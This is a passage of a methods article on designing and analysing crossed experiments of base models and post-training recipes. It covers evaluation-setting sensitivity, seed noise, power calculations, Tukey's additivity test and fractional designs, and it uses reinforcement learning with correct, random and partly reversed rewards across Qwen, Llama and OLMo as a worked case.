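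Question difficulty and sampling temperature need tuning as well as learning rate. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that training worked only when the difficulty of the questions matched the model's ability, so using one question set for strong and weak bases creates an interaction between base and recipe. In testing, temperature controls how random the output is, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it could change a model's score by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning it for each model and then holding it fixed across tasks.

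Their own table suggests that even careful settings can be wrong for one base model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, against 64.6% for its 7B counterpart and 57.5% for its own instruction-tuned version. The gap looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of ability. The untrained model should get as much prompt and decoding tuning as the trained one, and the same number of attempts per question.

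### Recipes developed on one family

Unequal tuning often happens before the experiment starts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning directly from base models mostly used Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues' short recipe is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen template. When researchers apply such a recipe unchanged to Llama, they use a learning rate, response length and question difficulty that were chosen by testing only on Qwen.

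Training data can give one family the same advantage. If a Qwen model wrote the example responses, they are probably closer to what a Qwen base would write anyway, so that base needs to change less than a Llama base does. Experimenters may then credit Qwen's pretraining for a gain that comes partly from the teacher and student belonging to the same family. Before training, they can check the probability each base assigns to the responses. A large difference suggests that the data may favor one base, but doesn't prove that the data caused any later difference in gains.

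A cleaner test crosses two recipes, each developed on one of the bases. Call them R_A and R_B. The home advantage is

(*y*_A,R_A − *y*_A,R_B) − (*y*_B,R_A − *y*_B,R_B),

which is positive if each recipe does relatively better on the family it came from. If a second recipe is too expensive, one developed on a third family, with responses written by people or by a model from that third family, at least favours neither base by design.

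### Evaluation settings that reorder the models

Test settings can decide which of several trained models ranks first. *SafetyRepro* tested this on three chat models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B, using five alignment benchmarks. It varied four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three numbers of worked examples and two ways of scoring. Decoding was either greedy, which always takes the most likely token, or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. Four of the benchmarks allowed 48 combinations of settings, and the fifth allowed 12.

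On XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared under some combination. Leaving out the most random decoding reduced this to five. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 47.9% of the combinations favoured the model that the majority ranked lower in one pair. Part of that disagreement came from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things, but when only written answers counted, the largest minority for any pair was still 36.1%.

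The shares of variance for written answers, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Model | Template, decoding and examples | Interactions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1 | 34.7 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 1.8 | 26.6 | 48.4 | 23.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4 | 18.7 | 41.0 | 14.9 |
| XSTest | 9.3 | 22.2 | 53.9 | 14.6 |

The settings account for more of the variance than the choice of model does on three of the four benchmarks. Interactions account for the largest share on all four, and they include interactions between models and settings as well as some between different settings. *SafetyRepro* sensibly treats the exact shares as rough, since there are only three models and another standard way of dividing the variance lowers the settings' share on XSTest from 22.2% to 12.4%.

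These are finished chat models, so this isn't a crossed experiment. But if they had been three bases with one recipe, a researcher who used only one test configuration could have concluded that any of the three had the best pretraining for XSTest, depending on the configuration. Researchers running a cross should therefore choose the main test configuration before looking at the results, then repeat the comparison under several others.

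Numerical precision is one of those settings. Storing weights in 4 bits rather than 16 changed scores by a median of 1.7 points in *SafetyRepro*'s paired tests, but under one XSTest configuration Yi scored 70.5% with 4-bit weights and 49.8% with 16-bit weights. The testing software also affects scores. Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7% on TruthfulQA in three popular testing packages with nominally the same settings, because the packages presented and scored the possible answers differently.

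### What a paper must report

Published scores often can't be reproduced without these details. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested released models with one checker and matched numbers of attempts. The model Open-RS3 had a published score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest, but scored 30.9% in their test. Hochlehnert and colleagues independently got 29.7%. Unusually, *MGE-PO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method, lists its own prompt templates, model revisions, checker versions and answer-extraction rules as undocumented.

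For someone else to check a cross, the paper needs to give the following for every cell:

- the exact revision of the base model and tokenizer, and whatever is known about instruction-like data in its pretraining;
- the full text of the training template, with special tokens, the end and padding tokens, and which tokens count towards the loss;
- the length limit in training and the share of examples that it cut;
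- the learning rate and its schedule, batch size, number of steps and number of training runs;
- every setting tried on each base, the rule for choosing among them, and the results under shared settings as well as tuned ones;
- who or which model wrote the training responses, and which base the recipe's developers used;
- the untrained base's score under each prompt format tried, with the same test and number of attempts as the trained model;
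- the test prompt, worked examples, temperature and other sampling settings, output limit, stop tokens and random seeds;
- the benchmark version, the checks for leaked questions, the checker and its version, the testing software, the hardware and the numerical precision;
- the share of outputs that hit the limit, refused or gave no readable answer;
- the individual outputs and trained checkpoints, so that others can rescore both ends of every gain.

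## How many models, runs and combinations are needed

Suppose a recipe adds 20 points to base A and 15 to base B. Even if the experimenter matched every setting carefully, the 5-point difference could be luck. To check, the experimenter could sample new answers from the same trained models, train both models again with a new random seed, or repeat the experiment on other base models. Each reveals a different source of noise, and published error bars rarely cover more than the noise from sampling answers.

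### Sampling the answers again

Scores on small tests vary a lot between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, ten times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Open-RS3 was trained from the same model, so its 29.7% in the retest described earlier is a gain of one point. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations for tests this small. They also saw one model's AIME score change by up to 8 points between computing clusters, which is a good reason to test every cell on the same hardware.

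*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each evaluation 30 times, covering 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model, such as searching a tree of partial solutions). The best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a single run of each would miss the better one almost a quarter of the time. The typical 95% confidence interval was about 5 points wide after three runs, 2 to 3 after ten and just under 2 after thirty. Always taking the most likely token did not remove the variation. However, *ReasonBENCH* accessed most of the models through commercial services, where changes in hardware or batching between calls may be responsible, so this result may not carry over to models run locally.

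Repeating a test on the same questions also doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from sampling answers and a part from sampling questions. For a model that scores 28.7% on 30 questions, the usual formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one evaluation. Sampling answers contributes 4.8 points and, because variances add, sampling questions contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²) ≈ 6.7 points. Averaging ten evaluations on the same questions reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 but leaves the 6.7 unchanged.

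Papers typically compute error bars either from the spread over repeated evaluations, which covers only the sampling of answers, or from the formula above, which covers the sampling of both answers and questions. Neither method includes noise from training.

### Training again

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The runs differed by up to 7.7 points, while the error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4. That range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written. The weakest run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and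 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, but three runs give a poor estimate, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Other experiments have mostly found smaller values. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds, mostly between one and three points, with one of 6.9. *QLPO* (2026), which averages over five benchmarks, reports values between 0.4 and 0.7. Two points is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a single benchmark, and is close to the 2.1 points in the jailbreak study above.

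The noise may also differ between cells. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two differently fine-tuned versions of one model, and the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.19 and 1.08 points. With so few runs, a ratio that large would occur about 6% of the time if the true noise were equal.

If an experimenter trains *n* models for a cell and evaluates each of them *m* times, the cell's average has variance

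σ²_train/*n* + σ²_eval/(*nm*).

If the standard deviation is 2 points for training and the AIME's 4.8 for evaluation, one trained model evaluated ten times gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Evaluating that model a thousand times only lowers the error to 2.0, while training three models and evaluating each ten times lowers it to 1.4. Below, σ is the standard deviation between training runs of the same cell, including any remaining evaluation noise.

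### What one run per cell can show

With one run per cell, an experimenter can't separate interaction from noise. In a two-by-two table with no true interaction and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction contrast has a standard deviation of 4 points, so it will fall beyond ±8 points by chance about one time in twenty.

With one score per cell, a two-way model with interaction can't separate the interaction from noise, however many bases and recipes are added. A table with *I* bases and *J* recipes has *IJ* cells. The model needs one parameter for the mean, *I* − 1 for the bases, *J* − 1 for the recipes and (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) for the interaction, which add up to *IJ*. It therefore fits any table perfectly, and no data is left to estimate the noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across languages and benchmarks, leaves out its three-way interaction for this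 reason.

The statistician John Tukey found a partial way round the problem in 1949. Instead of letting every cell have its own interaction, Tukey's test assumes that the interaction is a product of the main effects:

γᵢⱼ = *k*αᵢβⱼ.

This has only one unknown, *k*, so the rest of the table can supply an estimate of the noise. Write *a*ᵢ for the average of row *i* minus the overall average, and *b*ⱼ for the same quantity for column *j*. The variation that the product explains is

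*S* = (Σ*y*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ)² / (Σ*a*ᵢ² Σ*b*ⱼ²).

The test divides the remaining unexplained variation by its (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, then divides *S* by the result. A large ratio is evidence that *k* isn't zero. The test can't be used on a two-by-two table, because zero degrees of freedom remain.

A positive *k* means that strong bases gain extra from strong recipes, and a negative one often indicates a ceiling. Suppose three bases are at −10, 0 and +10 points from the average, three recipes are at −5, 0 and +5, and *k* is 0.04. The best recipe then gives the best base 2 points more than the main effects predict, and gives the worst base 2 points less. This is usually a removable interaction, since

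μ + α + β + *k*αβ = (μ − 1/*k*) + (1 + *k*α)(1 + *k*β)/*k*,

and taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum. A positive result from Tukey's test is therefore a reason to try another scale before concluding anything about pretraining.

The test rarely detects other patterns of interaction. For example, if each of two recipes works best on the family it came from, and the bases have equal averages, every α is zero and so is the product, however large the interaction. Šimeček and Šimečková (2012), in *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test*, simulated tables with ten rows and up to fifty columns. Tukey's test detected the interaction well when it was a product of the main effects, but failed almost completely when the column part of the product was unrelated to the columns' averages. Their modified test, which estimates *k* together with the row and column effects, detects far more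 of these cases. For tables with fewer than 20 rows or columns, which includes nearly any cross of base models, they advise setting its threshold by simulation or by shuffling the residuals.

### The cost of detecting an interaction

Now take two bases and two recipes with *n* runs in each cell, so that each cell average has variance σ²/*n*. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four of these averages. Because they are independent, their variances add, giving 4σ²/*n*. The main effect is the difference between the recipes averaged over the two bases, or half the sum of two differences, so its variance is ¼ × 4σ²/*n* = σ²/*n*. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's.

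If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching the same ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, shows that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

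The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if one recipe beats the other by 25 points on A and 15 on B, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The factor falls to 4 if the advantages are 30 and 10 points, and to 1 if they are 40 and 0. Someone who expects a recipe to work on one family and fail on another therefore needs far fewer runs than someone who expects a moderate difference.

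For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting an interaction of size Δ equal to 2.8 × 2σ/√*n* and solving gives

*n* = 4 × (2.8σ/Δ)².

With σ = 2 and Δ = 5, the formula gives 5.02, or about five runs per cell. The smallest possible cross, with two base models and two recipes, therefore needs about twenty trained models. This assumes that σ is known. If it has to be estimated from the same twenty runs, the power falls to about 75%, and six runs per cell are safer. Detecting a 2.5-point interaction takes about twenty runs per cell. With the 4.4-point spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 24 runs per cell.

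Fewer runs are needed when one of the columns is "no post-training". The base model without post-training is a single fixed checkpoint, so it has no training noise, and if its evaluation noise is negligible, the contrast's variance drops to 2σ²/*n*. The formula then gives 2.5 runs for each base, but about four are needed in practice because σ is hard to estimate from so few runs.

Pairing runs by seed can also reduce the number of runs needed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5B model with GRPO and with a newer algorithm, VEPO, using the same three seeds for both. Scores varied between seeds by about half a point, but VEPO's advantage was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of under 0.2. If the runs had been independent, the standard deviation of the difference would have been nearly 0.8. Three pairs is a small sample, and pairing helped less with the 7B model, but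 sharing seeds between recipes on the same base takes no extra compute.

The models in every cell should also answer the same questions. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 coding problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

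### Running only some of the combinations

A full cross quickly becomes impractical when a recipe has several optional parts, since five on/off choices already give 32 combinations. A fractional design runs only a balanced selection of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used one to test five changes to how a small language model is built and pretrained. The same design works for post-training recipes.

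The changes were a gate on the output of the attention layers (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), small "expert" networks of which only a few process each token (E), and a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a different kind of memory (H). Code each switch as +1 for on and −1 for off. Sengupta ran the 16 combinations for which

*x*_G *x*_M *x*_S *x*_E *x*_H = +1,

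which are those with one, three or all five switches on, and trained each with two seeds. Every comparison then uses all 32 runs, with 16 on each side.

Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Multiplying both sides of the rule by *x*_S *x*_E *x*_H gives *x*_G *x*_M = *x*_S *x*_E *x*_H, since each squared code is 1. The column of signs that measures the interaction of G with M is therefore identical to the column for the three-way interaction of S, E and H. Statisticians call this aliasing. Each single effect is likewise aliased with the four-way interaction of the other switches. More seeds can't separate aliased effects, because every new seed repeats the same columns, but running some or all of the other 16 combinations can.

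The results are changes in the model's prediction error, in nats, so negative numbers are improvements. The margin of error, adjusted for 15 comparisons, was about ±0.0043.

| Effect | Aliased with | Average over two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (E) | GMSH | −0.0983 |
| Muon (M) | GSEH | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid (H) | GMSE | −0.0365 |
| Normalization (S) | GMEH | −0.0194 |
| Gate (G) | MSEH | +0.0018 |
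| M with H | GSE | +0.0122 |
| G with M | SEH | +0.0116 |
| S with E | GMH | −0.0111 |
| M with E | GSH | −0.0092 |

The gains mostly add up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest error of the 16 with both seeds. But the interactions aren't trivial compared with the smaller gains. If the three-way effects are negligible, the hybrid lowers the error by 0.049 without Muon and by only 0.024 with it. The gate lowered the plain model's error by 0.019 in a separate one-seed comparison but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. The experts' large gain may come from the added parameters, since they roughly tripled the model's total.

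Adding a second seed changed Sengupta's conclusions. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise by assuming that most effects were zero, which gave a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020. The standard deviation measured from repeated runs was 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because it included real effects, and with it only E, M and H would have been distinguishable from zero.

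In a crossed experiment, the base could be one of the five switches and four optional parts of a recipe the others. Sixteen of the 32 cells would then be enough to estimate how each part's effect depends on the base, provided that three-way interactions are small. Running half the cells doesn't work for a two-by-two table. If the only cells are base A with recipe 1 and base B with recipe 2, the effect of the base can't be separated from the effect of the recipe. Any comparison of two companies' chat models has the same problem.

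### From a few bases to base models in general

Two base models are enough to show that a recipe's effect differs between base models, but not to show what the recipe does to base models in general, however many seeds the experimenter runs. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to playing recorded calls to primates, similarly warns that testing 40 animals on two calls supports conclusions about those two calls, not about the types of call they represent.

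For a general claim, the analysis has to treat the bases as a random sample. Let the recipe's gain vary between bases with standard deviation τ. With *I* bases and *n* runs on each, and precisely measured starting scores, the average gain has variance

τ²/*I* + σ²/(*In*).

More seeds shrink only the second term. In the 2023 grid of instruction datasets, the large mixture's gains in mathematics were 10.5, 12.5, 15 and 25 points on OPT, Pythia, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, a standard deviation of 6.4. Using that spread, the 95% interval for the average gain would have roughly these widths:

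| Number of bases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±58 points |
| 3 | ±16 points |
| 5 | ±8 points |
| 10 | ±5 points |

The interval for two bases is extremely wide because two results give almost no information about how much the gains vary. With three bases, the interval can be too narrow. The gains on OPT, Pythia and LLaMA are close together, and a standard calculation from those three predicts that a fourth base would gain between 1 and 24 points, but LLaMA-2 gained 25.

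Suppose the budget covers twenty training runs, with τ = 6.4 and σ = 2. With ten runs on each of two bases, the average gain has a standard error of 4.5 points. With two runs on each of ten bases, the standard error is 2.1 points, so this second plan is much better for a general claim, and it still provides an estimate of σ. The first plan is better for a claim about how two particular bases differ.

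Several sizes of one model family don't count as separate draws, because they share data and methods. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) studies how accuracy in many languages grows with model size. It gives each family its own starting level and its own rate of growth, and warns that confidence intervals come out too narrow without these terms. The analysis of a cross can likewise give each family its own starting level and its own recipe effect. But a statistical model can't make up for having too few families. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reran its analysis treating its six models as a random sample, and described its estimate of the variation between models as substantially imprecise.

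Even ten model families would only loosely be a random sample. Researchers choose from the models that companies release, and those companies train on overlapping web text and copy each other's methods. If a recipe works equally well on all ten, that is weak evidence of how well it would work on a base model trained on very different data.

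## Reinforcement learning with correct, weak and random rewards on several base models

Most reinforcement learning experiments use far fewer than ten model families. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed research on faulty rewards and found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed why relying on one family is risky. They trained ten models from three families with each of five kinds of reward, one of which was decided by a coin flip. The coin-flip reward raised one Qwen base model's score by 21.4 points but did not help OLMo 2.

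### One question through GRPO

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which repeats four steps. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the group size is four.

1. **Sampling.** The current model writes four answers, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 384.
2. **Reward.** A program compares each result with the correct one, 408, and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. **Group-relative advantage.** The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
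4. **Update.** Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Let ρ be the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Training raises the average of min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)*A*) over all tokens, where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Tokens in the correct answer become more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The limits remove the incentive to push a probability much further in one round.

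The model then answers new questions and the cycle starts again.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Different base models therefore get different amounts of training signal from the same recipe. In groups of 16, a base model that solves a question 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only 15% of groups, while one that solves it half the time almost always produces both right and wrong answers.

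With random rewards, a coin flip for each answer replaces the checker. The rewards might be 0, 1, 1 and 0, giving advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the update then makes the correct answer less likely. The next set of flips may do the opposite. Because the flips don't depend on what the model wrote, every answer has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point out that a good model's penalized answers are mostly right, just as its rewarded ones are, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards work.

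### The design of the grid

The grid has seven base models: Qwen2.5-Math and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 at 7B and 1.5B, OLMo2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. The other three are instruction-tuned versions of the OLMo and the two Llamas. All the rewards are 0 or 1:

- **Correct:** 1 if the answer matches the answer key.
- **Majority vote:** before training, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the key.
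- **Format:** 1 if the response puts anything at all in an answer box.
- **Incorrect:** the experimenters keep only questions where the majority answer is wrong, and reward responses that match the wrong answer.
- **Random:** 1 with probability 0.5.

Each round used 64 questions with 16 answers each, and the experimenters split these 1,024 answers into eight updates. The learning rate was the same throughout, and the main results are scores after 300 steps. One run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs, so the 50 trained cells used roughly 9,600 GPU-hours, which is probably why the main grid shows a single curve for each cell.

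Two parts of the recipe differed between models. The Qwen2.5-Math models received their official system prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, while the others had no system prompt. The majority-vote labels also came from the model being trained, so weaker models trained on less accurate labels.

### Results on MATH-500

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% and improved with every reward. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, 27.1 with majority vote, 24.1 with incorrect labels, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with the format reward. The table compares it with two other models. The table's last column also includes one-shot training, which uses a single question with its correct answer.

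| Model | Before training | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with the other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | +29.1 | +13.8 to +27.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | +15.5 | −8.3 to +0.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | +7.4 | −11.5 to +7.2 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained accuracy with every reward, by 13.2 to 34.4 points. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.2 points from majority vote, nearly as much as from correct rewards, and lost accuracy with the rest. Its majority-vote gain fits the difference in answer keys, since a model that starts at 36.8% accuracy will label far more questions correctly than one that starts at 9.0%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by one of the co-authors, likewise suggests that majority vote may depend on how reliable the model already is.

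The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with random rewards. By step 300 the order had reversed, with 63.2% for format and 70.8% for random. The published figures have changed between versions, so these gains differ slightly from those Chandak and colleagues examined.

### One interaction from the grid

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points after training with random rewards, while OLMo2-7B's change was between −8.3 and +0.4. The interaction contrast, which is the difference between these changes, is therefore between 21.4 − 0.4 = 21.0 and 21.4 + 8.3 = 29.7 points. If repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, the contrast has a standard deviation of 2.8, because only two of the four cells (each model before and after training) involve training. A single run per cell is enough to detect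 an interaction this large.

With correct rewards, the gap between Qwen's and OLMo's gains is smaller, at 29.1 − 15.5 = 13.6 points, and it nearly disappears in log-odds. On that scale, correct rewards raised Qwen by 1.32 and OLMo by 1.19, whereas random rewards raised Qwen by 0.91 and OLMo by at most 0.05. For this pair, then, the effect of the reward depends on the base model mainly when the reward is uninformative.

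Subtracting the random column from the correct one shows how much the information in the reward added, which was 7.7 points on Qwen and between 15.1 and 23.8 on OLMo. The difference between the two models' gains depends on four trained cells, so its standard deviation is about 4 points, and its lower end, 7.4 points, could still be chance. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as a control. Without that control, a researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could credit it with 20 points that a random reward would also have produced.

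The size of the interaction also depends on Qwen's starting score, which was low, as Chandak and colleagues objected. Shao and colleagues tested other prompts on the untrained model and got 63.2% with the one from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and 68.8% with meaningless placeholder Latin. If random rewards still led to 70.8%, the gain from the 63.2% start would be 7.6 points, and the contrast with OLMo would be between 7.2 and 15.9 points, a third to a half of its original size. However, they reported this prompt search only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and OLMo's 9.0% start may be too low for similar reasons.

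Models from the same family generally responded alike, which is another reason to count families rather than individual models. Smaller models tended to gain less from random rewards. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 steps and gained 4.9 points on AMC, a set of school competition problems. Changing the probability of a random reward made little difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001. At 0.001, only about one question in each round of 64 has any rewarded answer. At zero, all advantages are zero and the model did not change.

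### Newer questions

MATH-500 is older than all of these models, so Shao and colleagues also tested on the AIME contests from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 questions appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the grid. On the 2024 contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards, 10.3 from the format reward, and 10.2 each from incorrect and random rewards. On the 2025 contest, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

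Each score is an average of eight attempts at 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points for single attempts at AIME, which implies 1.7 points for an average of eight and 2.4 for the difference between two such averages. The 2024 gains are therefore well outside the noise from sampling answers, while even the largest weak-reward gain on the 2025 test is less than twice that noise. Leaked questions would produce this drop in gains from 2024 to 2025, but so would unfamiliar questions that Qwen's existing habits don't help with, which is the explanation Shao and colleagues favour.

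### Two published methods on other families

Shao and colleagues then took two methods that other researchers had developed on Qwen and ran them on all ten models for 100 steps. One-shot reinforcement learning trains repeatedly on a single question with a correct answer. Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards answers that match the current model's most common answer. Both methods improved the Qwen models as much as correct rewards did, but with few exceptions they did not improve the Llama or OLMo models.

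This is good evidence that the published recipes don't transfer as they stand, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work on other base models. Shao and colleagues did not tune test-time training extensively for the new bases. For one-shot training, they used the same question for every model, although its inventors had suggested choosing a different one for each. They also left out a term of the original training objective. Such differences can lower scores considerably even on Qwen. Their one-shot version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's released model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. A Llama model that gains nothing may need a different question or setting.

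Starting from a finished chat model can also hide a reward's effect. Qwen's instruction-tuned models and Tülu 3 8B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, improved little with almost every reward, including the correct one. When such a model doesn't improve, it may only be because earlier training already produced the gains the reward could have given.

### Correct rewards across ten bases

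OLMo's 15.5-point gain shows that reinforcement learning can work outside the Qwen family. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested this more widely, using GRPO with correct rewards on ten base models from four families, and all ten improved. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH-500 before and after training, along with the average gain over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Grade-school problems | MATH-500 | Average gain, six tests |
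|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | +13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | +17.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | +22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | +22.3 |
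| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | +16.0 |

Which base model gains most from correct rewards depends on the test. On grade-school problems, Llama gained 39.5 points and Qwen2.5 7B only 3.5, though Qwen had less than 12 points left to gain. On MATH-500, Qwen gained 13.6 points and Llama 9.4, but in log-odds the two gains are almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.64. Neither comparison supports a general claim that Qwen responds better to correct rewards.

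Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears in both experiments and finished with almost the same score on MATH-500, 78.5% in Shao and colleagues' grid and 80.2% here. It gained 29.1 points in their grid but only 16.6 here, because it started at 49.4% there and 63.6% here.

The experimenters used the same training hyperparameters for all ten bases but varied the prompts and questions. They gave Llama, Mistral 7B and the two smallest Qwen models simpler prompts, because complex ones often made training unstable in models that were bad at following instructions. They also matched the difficulty of the training questions to the model. These adjustments make the comparison fairer to weak bases, but the gains don't show what one fixed recipe would do. Testing also differed, since for these scores the untrained models always took the most likely token while the trained ones sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

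Accuracy rose on all ten base models, but their reasoning changed in different ways. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to label behaviors in responses to olympiad problems. In Mistral Small 24B, checking an answer and backtracking from a failed attempt rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already did this often and changed little. Mistral 7B's responses became longer, but many were incoherent text in several languages.

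Training seems to have done more for Mistral Small than make solutions it could already produce more common. If that were its only effect, the untrained model should catch up when allowed many attempts. However, the trained model's accuracy with one attempt exceeded the untrained model's success rate with eight. When both had the same number of attempts, up to 128, the trained model kept a lead of 13 to 30 points on two sets of contest problems. The untrained model might still produce correct solutions too rarely for them to appear in 128 samples.

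### Partly wrong rewards

A checker that is sometimes wrong gives rewards that are neither fully correct nor random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a share of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. They used PPO, an older algorithm that usually estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average.

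If a fraction *f* of questions has reversed rewards, a right answer earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong answer earns *f*. The difference, 1 − 2*f*, is the average signal favouring right answers. It is 0.2 when 40% of rewards are reversed and zero at 50%. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, and learned nothing at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the average signal was 0.4, twice as strong as Qwen's at 40%. A weaker signal alone would only slow Llama's learning, so its collapse must depend on something else about the model or on how well the recipe suited it.

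Qwen's tolerance of reversed rewards looks less impressive against a higher baseline. The untrained model scored 4.8% in Lv and colleagues' evaluation but 64.6% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Reversed rewards lowered the final score by 3.8 points, which is a small part of the 71-point gain from 4.8% but about a third of the 11-point gain from 64.6%. Much of the apparent learning may have been the model recovering an ability that the prompt had hidden, which could be easy even with unreliable rewards. This calculation is approximate because the baselines come from two different evaluations.

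A study led by El Mansouri, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found large differences between models too. Random reward errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The study used a fixed amount of training and left out clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the set-up may explain part of the loss.

### What remains unexplained

Shao and colleagues' grid shows that a reward that works on one model family may fail on another. It can't show why, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in their data, starting scores, response style and fit to the recipe.

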